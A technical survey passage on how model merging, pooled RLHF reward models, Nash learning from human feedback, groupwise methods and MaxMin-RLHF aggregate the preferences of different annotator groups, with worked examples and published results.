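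On LLaMA-2 7B, this raised the hypervolume (higher is better) from 1.06 to 1.24 for helpfulness against harmlessness, and from 1.12 to 1.24 for helpfulness against humour. Xie and colleagues' method also moves the merged model further from the reference model, which may account for part of the gain. They evaluated it with reward models and GPT-4, without human judges.

### Logits that are not linear in the parameters

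The log-linear derivation fails when fine-tuning changes the features φ. Shi and colleagues proved this with a small two-layer network that chooses between three responses. Each of three rewards gives 1 to a different response and 0 to the others. The model trained on reward i uses its own hidden unit, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1.

Merging multiplies both of these weights by λ_i, so the response's logit becomes λ_i² instead of λ_i. With coefficients of 1/3 and 2/3, the logits are 1/9 and 4/9, so the group with twice the coefficient gets four times the influence. Shi and colleagues showed that no choice of coefficients gives the optimal policy for target weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

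This example is extreme because the three models share no non-zero weights. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to a large set of shared weights, and the product of two small changes is much smaller than either one. Rame and colleagues showed that the gap between the merged model's output and the average of the separate models' outputs shrinks quadratically as the models get closer together.

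Distance in parameter space can still be misleading. The attention layers of a language model compare words by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, so flipping the signs of both leaves the product unchanged. When Shi and colleagues did this in the last two layers of one of their models, the model behaved exactly as before, but merging it with another model gave noticeably worse results.

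The theory also differs from practice because language models write one token at a time. Even if the group models differ only in their final linear layer, merging them averages the logits for the next token, and the merged model converts these into probabilities before choosing each token. The resulting distribution over whole responses generally differs from the one given by the product formula, because that formula is exact only for one-token responses.

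### A three-way merge that favoured helpfulness

Measurements by Shi and colleagues show how far a real merge can depart from its coefficients. They trained three LLaMA-2 7B models, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. We can treat each quality as the reward of a group that cares about nothing else. They combined the models both by merging their weights and by averaging their logits. If the logits were linear in the parameters, both methods would produce the same model.

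| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| One of the three at random | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Equal merge | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Equal average of logits | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

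The equal merge scored higher than logit averaging on helpfulness and lower on the other two qualities. The same was true at all ten mixed weightings that Shi and colleagues tried. Merging evidently gave helpfulness more influence than its coefficient suggested, at the expense of harmlessness and humour. The developer could have discovered this only by measuring each reward.

Linear mode connectivity also failed here for harmlessness and humour, on which the equal merge scored below the lottery that draws one of the three models at random. The merge's average score was slightly lower too. The humour model had the highest average, so neither way of combining the models maximised the plain average of the scores. This does not contradict the derivation for logit averaging, whose objective also includes the KL penalty, but it shows how much the penalty can affect the choice of model. Averaging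 the scores also treats one point from each reward model as equal in value.

### Opposed rewards

Rame and colleagues found that merging compared more favourably with mixed-reward training when the rewards were more alike. In image generation, merging two models trained on different measures of beauty gave a better front than training on the mixture. Results worsened when the researchers added a reward inversely correlated with image quality. In captioning, mixed-reward training did better when the metrics included METEOR, which conflicted with the others. The researchers acknowledged that merging is likely to do less well when rewards are fully opposed.

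They offered two explanations. Models trained on opposed rewards end up further apart, which may break linear mode connectivity, and their rewards are likely to differ more in steepness. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* gives a bound that helps to judge the effect of distance. An equal merge of two trained models increases the loss, relative to the average of their losses, by at most

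(L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. If the two models have moved equally far from their starting point, the bound is twice as high when they have moved in opposite directions as when they have moved at right angles. It is a worst case, and Rame and colleagues found that merging still worked well after they had doubled the length of training for summarisation and captioning.

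If two groups have exactly opposed rewards, r and −r, an equal log-linear merge returns the reference model. This is the right utilitarian answer, because every gain for one group is an equal loss for the other and the KL penalty discourages any move away from the reference model. The quadratic derivation cannot describe this case, because −r has a trough where r has a peak, so its guarantees exclude the sharpest conflicts.

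*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* found that current merging techniques mostly fail to extract useful updates from varied models that may conflict. This suggests that merging models trained on different annotator groups' preferences is least reliable on the questions that divide the groups, which are also the questions where the choice of welfare rule matters.

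### Text degeneration

A merged model can also produce text that serves no group. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* (Qing, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) studied sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three popular merging methods, and found that merging can make text break down in places even when overall performance appears to improve.

The original experiments were more reassuring. Rame and colleagues measured the perplexity of merged models' summaries, a standard check of how natural a text is, as scored by another language model. The perplexity stayed between the values for the two models they had merged. However, the summaries were at most 32 tokens long, so the experiments could have missed a fault that affects only part of a longer text.

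Qing and colleagues studied both interpolation, which stays between the original models, and extrapolation, which goes beyond them. Extrapolation can fail badly. When Shi and colleagues merged two models with coefficients of 5 and −4, the merged model repeated a single word, while combining the logits with the same coefficients still gave readable text. Coefficients between 0 and 1 avoid such extreme extrapolation.

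Localised faults matter for fairness because an average reward can hide them. If the broken passages were mostly in a language or subject that one group uses more than others, that group would encounter most of them, even while the average rose.

### When "merging is utilitarian" is true

An equal merge maximises the groups' average penalised reward when the developer trained all the group models from the same reference model with the same KL penalty, and the parameter changes are small enough for the logits to respond almost linearly. This average represents the groups' welfare only if their rewards are also on a common scale. Under the same conditions, unequal merging coefficients act as welfare weights.

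If each group's model maximises that group's reward, but the rewards differ in steepness around their peaks, the merged model does not maximise the sum of rewards weighted by the merging coefficients. It may still maximise a weighted sum, but one that gives groups with steeper rewards less weight than their coefficients suggest. If steepness varies by direction or the network responds in a strongly non-linear way, the merged model may not maximise any weighted sum.

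A developer can test for this by computing the gradient of each group's penalised reward at the merged model. If the model maximises a weighted sum, the gradients multiplied by their groups' weights must add up to zero. With two groups, the gradients must point in opposite directions, and the ratio of their lengths determines the implied welfare weights. In the example with groups A and B, the gradients at the equal merge are −1 and 4 along the line between the peaks, so they cancel with weights of 4 to 1.

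In the example from Xie and colleagues, the gradients at the equal merge are (−2, 2) and (2, −8). No positive weights make these cancel, and a small step in the direction (−2, −1) raises both rewards. A real network's gradients are noisy and will never cancel exactly, but a large remainder would indicate that further training could help both groups.

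## A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons

Standard RLHF pools all the annotators' comparisons, ignores who made them, and fits one reward model. If annotators have different reward functions, this model can rank responses differently from the average of the groups' rewards, however much data the developer collects. Training on it may therefore not follow the utilitarian rule. The pooled reward does match the average when all annotators share one reward function.

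### A mild majority against an intense minority

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B by a reward gap of 1, and the other 30% prefer B by a gap of 5. If the two groups' rewards are on a common scale, the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the utilitarian rule selects B.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, majority annotators choose A 73.1% of the time and minority annotators choose it 0.7% of the time. In the pooled data, A therefore wins

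0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 51.4%

of the comparisons. The single reward gap that fits this frequency is 0.055 in favour of A, so the pooled model prefers the wrong response. Aouad and colleagues, who use a similar example, point out that this remains true however strongly the minority feels. Its members already choose B almost every time, so a larger gap barely changes the data.

Merging separate models would give a different answer. Models fitted to each group have reward gaps of 1 and −5, so a log-linear merge with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 has a gap of −0.8. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives each response half the time, the merged model gives A 31% of the time and the pooled model 51%. The results differ because fitting the groups separately converts their choice frequencies into reward gaps before averaging, while pooling averages the frequencies first and loses the information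 about how strongly each group feels.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical college-admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which helps most users a little but seriously harms those who need the money.

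### The fitted reward follows the Borda count

With more than two responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled reward ranks them by Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a random rival. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons that a wins against b, and let σ be the logistic function. Setting the derivative of the fitting loss to zero for response a gives

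Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The right-hand side is proportional to a's Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the reward model is flexible enough to fit any scores.

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and all of them always choose the response they rank higher. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so the pooled reward ranks B first. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have come first. Pooling therefore doesn't always follow the majority,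 and the developer's choice of responses to compare can decide which group's favorite comes first.

A less flexible reward model can make worse mistakes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* reports that, with linear rewards, Bradley–Terry fitting can rank response A below response B even when every annotator prefers A.

Asking for ratings instead of comparisons avoids the problem in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on people's utilities converges to the average utility, but this requires annotators to use the rating scale in the same way. They also propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, so a wide spread can reveal disagreement hidden in the pooled data.

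### Distortion: how much average welfare a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method learns. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))). The number s is the sharpness of people's choices and has nothing to do with the KL penalty β. Most of the bounds use the factor

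D = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.53 at s = 5 and close to s/2 when s is large.

The 70/30 example fits this model with s = 5. The majority gets 0.2 from A and nothing from B, while the minority gets 1 from B and nothing from A. The average utility is 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 0.30/0.14, or about 2.14.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
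|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF (Borda) | At most D², and at least about s for large s | Can grow exponentially with s, or without bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
| NLHF | D | D |
| Any method with one comparison per user | At least D | At least D |

An example with s = 5 shows why no method can guarantee better than D. Suppose 1% of users get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from any other, while the remaining 99% get 0 from a and 0.004 from every other response. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the data contain no sign that a's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response. With several comparisons per user, a method might detect the small group from patterns in its members' answers, but Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to RLHF and NLHF.

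The exponential bound comes from a case in which the pooled reward goes against the majority. With s = 10, suppose that 2 users in 10,000 value response b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often, about 2.5 times in 10,000 compared with 2.2 for a. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the pooled reward ranks b above a, even though all but 2 users in 10,000 prefer a to b.

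Now suppose the reference model almost never produces c and the KL limit prevents the policy from changing this. RLHF then shifts almost all the probability to b, which has an average utility of 0.0002, even though a would have given 0.1.

This example works only if the compared responses differ greatly from those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can be when the comparisons use the reference model's own responses. Worst-case bounds also do not measure typical losses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a later paper, co-written by Haghtalab, whose title calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

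### Nash learning from human feedback

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often a random person would prefer the first. They then look for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each try to produce the response people prefer. Nash equilibrium is a different idea from Nash bargaining.

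The main example has three answers and three groups of equal size. Group 1 prefers answer 2 to answer 1, group 2 prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and group 3 prefers answer 3 to answer 2. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. Across the population, each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one of the other answers and loses two-thirds of its comparisons with the other, forming a cycle as in rock–paper–scissors. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time.

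A reward model cannot represent a cycle, so it gives all three answers the same score. A slight change in group sizes breaks the tie. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, answer 1 has the highest Borda count. RLHF without a KL penalty then gives answer 1 every time, even though group 1 prefers answer 2 to it. The equilibrium barely changes, giving the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time.

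NLHF's distortion bound has a short proof. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(s(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ s(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s

Let u be a user's utility from the NLHF policy's response and v their utility from the response of the policy with the highest average utility. The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against that policy, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. The highest achievable average utility is therefore at most D = 1/(4ℓ) times the NLHF policy's.

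But NLHF does not solve the problem of the intense minority. If one answer beats every other in the pooled comparisons, the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives that answer every time. In the 70/30 example, A wins 51.4% of the comparisons, so NLHF selects A, as pooled RLHF does.

### Guarantees for every group

NLHF's bound applies to the average over the whole population, so a smaller group may still do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to groups when a service knows something about its users and can give different users different responses.

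Groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) keeps a distribution over responses for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' distributions. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the distributions and weights of every group the user belongs to. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

With enough data, every group's distortion is at most D, measured against the best single distribution for that group, even when the groups overlap. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. If a group's members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the 70/30 example, GLHF could learn to give A to the majority and B to the minority.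 If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can guarantee better than D.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on two sets of ratings. In the first, 3,369 people rated four coffees. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The researchers gave the learner one simulated comparison per respondent and measured welfare with held-out ratings. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, where lower is better.

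| Policy | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF treating everyone as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, both population-wide methods raised average welfare but left the worst-served group worse off than a random choice of coffee would have. The simulated choices in these tests always followed the ratings, which corresponds to an infinite s. D is then infinite too and the theory gives no guarantee, so GLHF did much better than its bound. Neither test involved training a language model, and GLHF does not help a developer who must give everyone the same policy.

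### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep a single reward model but change how the developer fits it. They first show that, when rewards are linear and feature differences are normally distributed, the usual method produces a pooled parameter vector that points along a weighted average of the users' vectors. Each user is weighted by the average variance of their choices. This variance is 0.25 when someone is equally likely to pick either option but about 0.05 when they pick one option 95% of the time, so the usual method underweights people with firm preferences.

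The sign estimator replaces the usual loss with one that checks only whether the reward model puts each pair in the order the annotator chose. With enough data, the best-fitting reward agrees with the majority on every pair, provided a single reward function can. Its ranking matches the ranking by average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that every deviation from the average is as common as its opposite. Opposite deviations then cancel, so annotators split 50–50 between two responses with the same average utility, and a majority prefers the one with the higher average when they differ.

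In a test with 200 simulated people, GPT-4o-mini supplied preferences based on real people's survey answers. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned and true average preference vectors from 63° to 41°, and cut the share of comparisons on which the learned reward disagreed with the true average from about 13% to under 8%. These preferences did not meet the symmetry assumption, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But it fails in the 70/30 example, where the intense preferences are all on one side. It ranks A first because a majority of the comparisons favour A.

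### Welfare effects that cancel only on average

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that pooled RLHF has the same effect on each person's welfare as a lottery that draws an annotator at random for each question and follows their choice. The proof assumes that rewards are linear, that the mix of questions is the same in training and use, and that the model chooses between two responses with its fitted probabilities. In the 70/30 example, the lottery selects A 51.4% of the time.

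Training a single reward model on everyone's comparisons also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. If everyone in the majority always chose A, instead of 73% of the time, A's share would rise to 70%.

Giving slightly more weight to one training source, meaning one annotator's answers to one question, can change total welfare. Another theorem in the same paper shows that, at the pooled optimum, these effects average to zero across all sources. If the developer had chosen the weights to maximise welfare, each effect would be zero.

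In the 70/30 example, average welfare falls by 0.8 for each unit of probability that moves from B to A. Giving more weight to the majority moves the probability of A from 0.514 towards 0.731, which changes welfare at a rate of −0.8 × 0.217 = −0.17. Giving more weight to the minority moves it towards 0.007, which changes welfare at a rate of 0.8 × 0.507 = 0.41. These effects cancel when weighted by 70% and 30%, but the developer could raise average welfare by giving the minority more weight. Increasing the minority's share of the comparisons from 30% to 32% would make the pooled reward rank B first.

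Raising average welfare can still leave some people worse off than random choices would. This happened under both pooled RLHF and the utilitarian optimum in an analysis of 2,387 annotators' preferences over language-model responses.

### Whose ratings, and what happens to disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how these choices affect fine-tuned models. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time.

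The researchers used DPO to fine-tune seven models on different groups' ratings and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, and 0.046 higher after training on ratings from White rather than Black participants.

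How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect:

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's judgement | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Dropping every response that raters disagreed about also left far less training data, which may explain much of the weak result in the last row. But averaging and majority voting both reduce several ratings to one label per response, and averaging lowered toxicity more, probably in part because an average keeps some information about how strongly people felt. Consistent with this, toxicity fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings and by 0.198 with binary ones. Lower toxicity does not necessarily mean higher average welfare, however, and Ali and colleagues did not measure how satisfied each group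 was with the resulting models.

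## MaxMin-RLHF: training for the worst-off group

A pooled reward model can favour the majority's response even when the minority has far more at stake. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed fitting a separate reward model to each group and then training one policy by the max-min rule. They also proved a lower bound on how much a group loses from pooling.

### What a group loses under one reward model

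A group's alignment gap is the penalised reward it would get from a policy trained only for it, minus the penalised reward it gets from the pooled policy. Chakraborty and colleagues state the bound as

gap ≥ C · ε(1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the preference data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C is a positive constant that depends on the KL penalty and the features of the responses. The guaranteed loss therefore grows with the group's distinctiveness and shrinks as its share rises.

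The proof begins with how often each group chooses each response. In the 70/30 example, the groups' frequencies of choosing A differ by 0.724. The pooled frequency differs from the minority's by 0.7 × 0.724 = 0.507 but from the majority's by only 0.3 × 0.724 = 0.217. The rest of the proof converts this gap in frequencies into a difference between reward models and then into a loss of reward.

The published formula has a slip in its last step, which squares the difference between the reward models but not the factor ε(1 − η). The factor should be ε²(1 − η)², which is smaller because neither ε nor 1 − η exceeds 1, but still rises with ε and falls with η.

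We can also compute the gap exactly, because a group's penalised reward is below its maximum by β times the KL divergence from the group's own best policy. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives each response half the time, the gap is 1.88 for the minority and 0.11 for the majority. The minority's gap falls to 1.19 if its share rises to 50%, and rises to 2.66 if its share falls to 10%.

With more than two groups, ε is positive only if the group is further from some other group than all the rest are. The bound therefore covers only groups at the edge of the range of opinion, so it does not cover a small group with middling preferences.

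Chakraborty and colleagues call the theorem an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. But if two groups have different ideal policies, any single policy, including a max-min policy, falls short of the ideal for at least one of them. The researchers appeal to the egalitarian principle to argue that max-min is the best compromise, because the theorem shows only that pooling cannot satisfy everyone.

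### Sorting annotators into groups

Developers often do not know which annotators share a reward function. Chakraborty and colleagues infer this from the annotators' choices by expectation-maximisation (EM). The developer decides how many groups to look for, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps until the groups settle:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model under which that annotator's recorded choices, taken together, are most probable.
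2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of its assigned annotators.

This needs several comparisons per annotator. Suppose one reward model gives each of an annotator's choices a 70% chance and another gives each a 40% chance. A single comparison favours the first model by a factor of only 1.75, but ten favour it by a factor of about 270. More comparisons may not always help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work arguing that pairwise choices alone can be too little to separate hidden groups, and that developers may need richer feedback.

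In the researchers' own test, EM sorted 60 simulated annotators into two groups without error by the fourth round. The groups had received opposite instructions, which made them easy to tell apart.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried a harder case with a different clustering method. Each of their 60 simulated raters preferred concise, detailed or technical answers and followed that preference 80–85% of the time. The researchers grouped the raters by the content and length of the responses each had chosen. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

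Even so, separate reward models predicted 67.9% of the raters' choices, compared with 46.9% for a pooled model. The pooled model did worse than chance, so some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Gopinadh and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards.

### The training loop

Once each group has a reward model, every round of training has three steps:

1. Estimate each group's average reward from the current policy.
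2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward, minus the usual KL penalty.

In the two-group example with quadratic rewards, A's loss is t² and B's is 4(1 − t)², where t is the model's position between A's peak at 0 and B's at 1. At t = 0.5, B has the larger loss, so the loop moves the model towards B. It settles near t = 0.67, where the losses are equal, and begins to alternate between the groups. B's reward is twice as steep as A's there, so one update for B cancels two for A, and the loop spends about two-thirds of its updates on A. These shares match the implied welfare weights found earlier for the max-min rule, 2 for A to 1 for B.

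The loop compares each group's average over all prompts, so a group can get poor answers on one subject while its average stays above another group's. A developer could instead take the minimum across groups on each question. Developers can also look for a max-min compromise by mixing existing policies instead of retraining.

The training loop does not directly use group size. A group with 1% of the annotators gets the same protection as one with 99%, and splitting a group into two identical halves does not change the result. But a few annotators with unusual preferences can determine the result if the clustering gives them their own group.

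### The worst-off group depends on where rewards start

The loop can find the lowest average only if the groups' rewards share a zero and a unit, which preference data do not supply. In the 70/30 example, the minority's rewards for A and B could be 0 and 5, or −5 and 0. The table shows what max-min training would do under three choices of zero, again with β = 1 and an even reference model.

| Majority's rewards for A and B | Minority's rewards for A and B | Group with the lower average after training | Probability of A |
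|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 5 | Majority | 73% |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | −2.5 and 2.5 | Neither | 50% |
| 1 and 0 | −5 and 0 | Minority | 0.7% |

All three rows describe the same preferences. In the top row the majority gets exactly the policy it would choose for itself, and in the bottom row the minority does. In the middle row each group's average reward under the reference model is set to zero, and max-min then leaves the reference model unchanged.

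MaxMin-RLHF as published directly compares the average rewards from each group's reward model, so an arbitrary offset in one reward model could determine which group the training serves. A developer using the method should at least choose each reward model's zero point deliberately, for example by setting the reference model's average reward to zero.

### Experiments with simulated annotators

The smaller experiment used GPT-2 to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset. In the preference data, 80% of people preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Pooled RLHF produced very positive reviews but didn't keep them short, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

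Compromise is easy in this case because the majority was largely indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so a short, positive review satisfied both. Pooling had neglected the minority even though serving it would have made little difference to the majority.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of opposed groups. GPT-4 played all the annotators, following a one-line instruction for each group:

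- P1A wanted answers an elementary school student could understand, and P1B wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand.
- P2A wanted concise answers, and P2B wanted very informative ones.
- P3A wanted friendly, funny answers, and P3B wanted unfriendly ones.

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained single reward models on different mixtures of P1A and P1B annotators and measured how often the models predicted each group's choices.

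| Majority : minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6 : 1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority had already happened at 2 to 1, where accuracy was below 50%. At 10 to 1, the reward model usually gave the higher score to the response the minority liked less. A policy trained on such a model would tend to move away from what the minority wants.

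The researchers then trained policies and asked GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won under each group's preference. The ratios show how the annotators for each single reward model were split between the groups, with group A as the majority.

| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
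| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1 : 1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2 : 1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6 : 1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10 : 1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

Compared with the 10-to-1 policies, max-min raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points and did not lower the majority's. But the max-min reward models appear to come from an even split of annotators, so the 1-to-1 policies are a fairer comparison. Max-min's average advantage over those is about 3 points.

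The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. No single difference between max-min and the 1-to-1 policies is therefore convincing, although max-min had the higher win rate for all six groups. The minority's losses under the lopsided mixtures are larger and appear in all three pairs.

One policy beat the original model both for people who wanted friendly answers and for people who wanted unfriendly ones, which is also odd. Part of the gain may come from general improvements that both groups reward, in which case the groups' preferences conflict less than the instructions suggest.

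### Objections to training for the minimum

Each update serves only one group, so it may undo the progress of the previous one. This is less of a problem if the updates are small, because a group that loses too much becomes the worst-off and gets the next update. It is more of a problem when the same group stays worst-off throughout, because the loop then trains for that group alone, as in the top and bottom rows of the table of reward zeros.

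A group can also stay at the bottom because its reward model is poor. If its annotators contradict one another, the reward model scores responses almost equally, and no policy can raise the group's average much. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives a general example with two data sources, one of which has noise that no model can correct. Training to minimise the worst loss concentrates on the noisy source. The resulting model falls up to 0.21 short of the best available model for a source, while a model chosen to minimise this shortfall, or regret, falls at most 0.03 short.

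A developer could apply the same idea to annotator groups by training for the group that is furthest below its own best policy. Adding a constant to a group's rewards does not change its regret, so the choice of zero no longer matters, though the groups' rewards still need a common unit. In the 70/30 example, minimising the larger regret gives A 22% of the time under all three choices of zero, and each group ends up 0.57 below its best.

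But minimising regret can leave a group badly off, because a group has little regret when every available answer is bad for it. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* itself includes a case where minimising the worst loss is arguably the right choice.

The most serious objection to max-min is that a hard-to-please group can hold back everyone else. Suppose one policy gives two groups rewards of 0.10 and 0.20, and another gives them 0.09 and 0.90. Max-min selects the first policy, so the second group loses 0.70 for the first to gain 0.01.

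Defenders of max-min can point to the opposite failure, in which averaging favours a policy that makes a worse-off minority even worse off. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares two policies. Switching from the first to the second gives most people a fixed amount more and a hard-to-serve minority the same amount less. Averaging favours the switch because more people gain than lose. If the minority is 10% of the population and the change is 1 for everyone, the average rises by 0.8. Max-min rejects the switch if the minority is already worse off, because the worst-off group would end up with less.

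Some rules fall between these extremes. *Projection Optimization* (2025) connects max-min RLHF to the p = −∞ end of a family of aggregation rules, and a developer can choose a less extreme p. In the example above, the power mean with p = −1 is 0.13 for the first policy and 0.16 for the second, so it selects the second. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) acknowledges that optimising for the worst case can harm the average, and offers an objective that blends the two.

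GLHF avoids much of the conflict between groups by serving them differently. Brodkey and colleagues contrast its guarantee with methods that only minimise the largest loss of any group. GLHF sets a separate standard for each group, so one hard-to-please group does not lower the standard for the others.

### Small minorities and SharedRep-RLHF

Training a separate reward model for each group protects a minority from being outvoted, but the minority's model has little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell, and the two groups reached rough parity only when that share was about 20%.

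Their remedy is to let the groups share what their preferences have in common. People who disagree about tone may still agree that an answer should be correct, and everyone's comparisons can help a model to recognise correctness. SharedRep-RLHF gives group u the reward

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · (B w_u)

Here φ(x, y) is a long list of features from a frozen language model. The matrix B combines these into K shared traits, and w_u contains the weight that group u places on each trait. The developer fits B on everyone's comparisons and w_u on group u's own, in a single training run. This adds one shared layer to the frozen model, followed by a separate output for each group. Policy training then follows the max-min rule as before, though the theoretical version also subtracts a penalty for uncertain reward estimates.

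In the theory, each group's weights are non-negative and sum to one, so with K = 2 a minority's comparisons have to determine only one number instead of a separate weight for every feature. If the groups have no traits in common, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

Mukherjee and colleagues bound the error of a group's reward model under MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF. The main term of the bound shrinks as 1/√N_u for MaxMin-RLHF, where N_u is the number of comparisons from group u, and as 1/√N for SharedRep-RLHF, where N is the total number of comparisons. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, the term for MaxMin-RLHF is ten times as large as the one for SharedRep-RLHF, apart from constants. The SharedRep-RLHF bound seems too optimistic for very small groups, because it does not depend on N_u. If a group supplied no comparisons, its weights could not be learned from other groups'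 data, however much there was.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the linear form of their rewards makes comparisons between groups well defined, even though the rewards have no natural zero. The linear form fixes a zero mathematically, but it gives no reason to think that a score of zero means the same level of welfare for each group.

The experiments tested the method on film reviews and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority put 70% of the weight on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. For the mathematics, both groups put 20% of the weight on correctness. The majority put the other 80% on brevity, and the minority put it on explanations that use guiding questions. All the preferences came from formulas and automatic scorers. The table shows the minority's average score.

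| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
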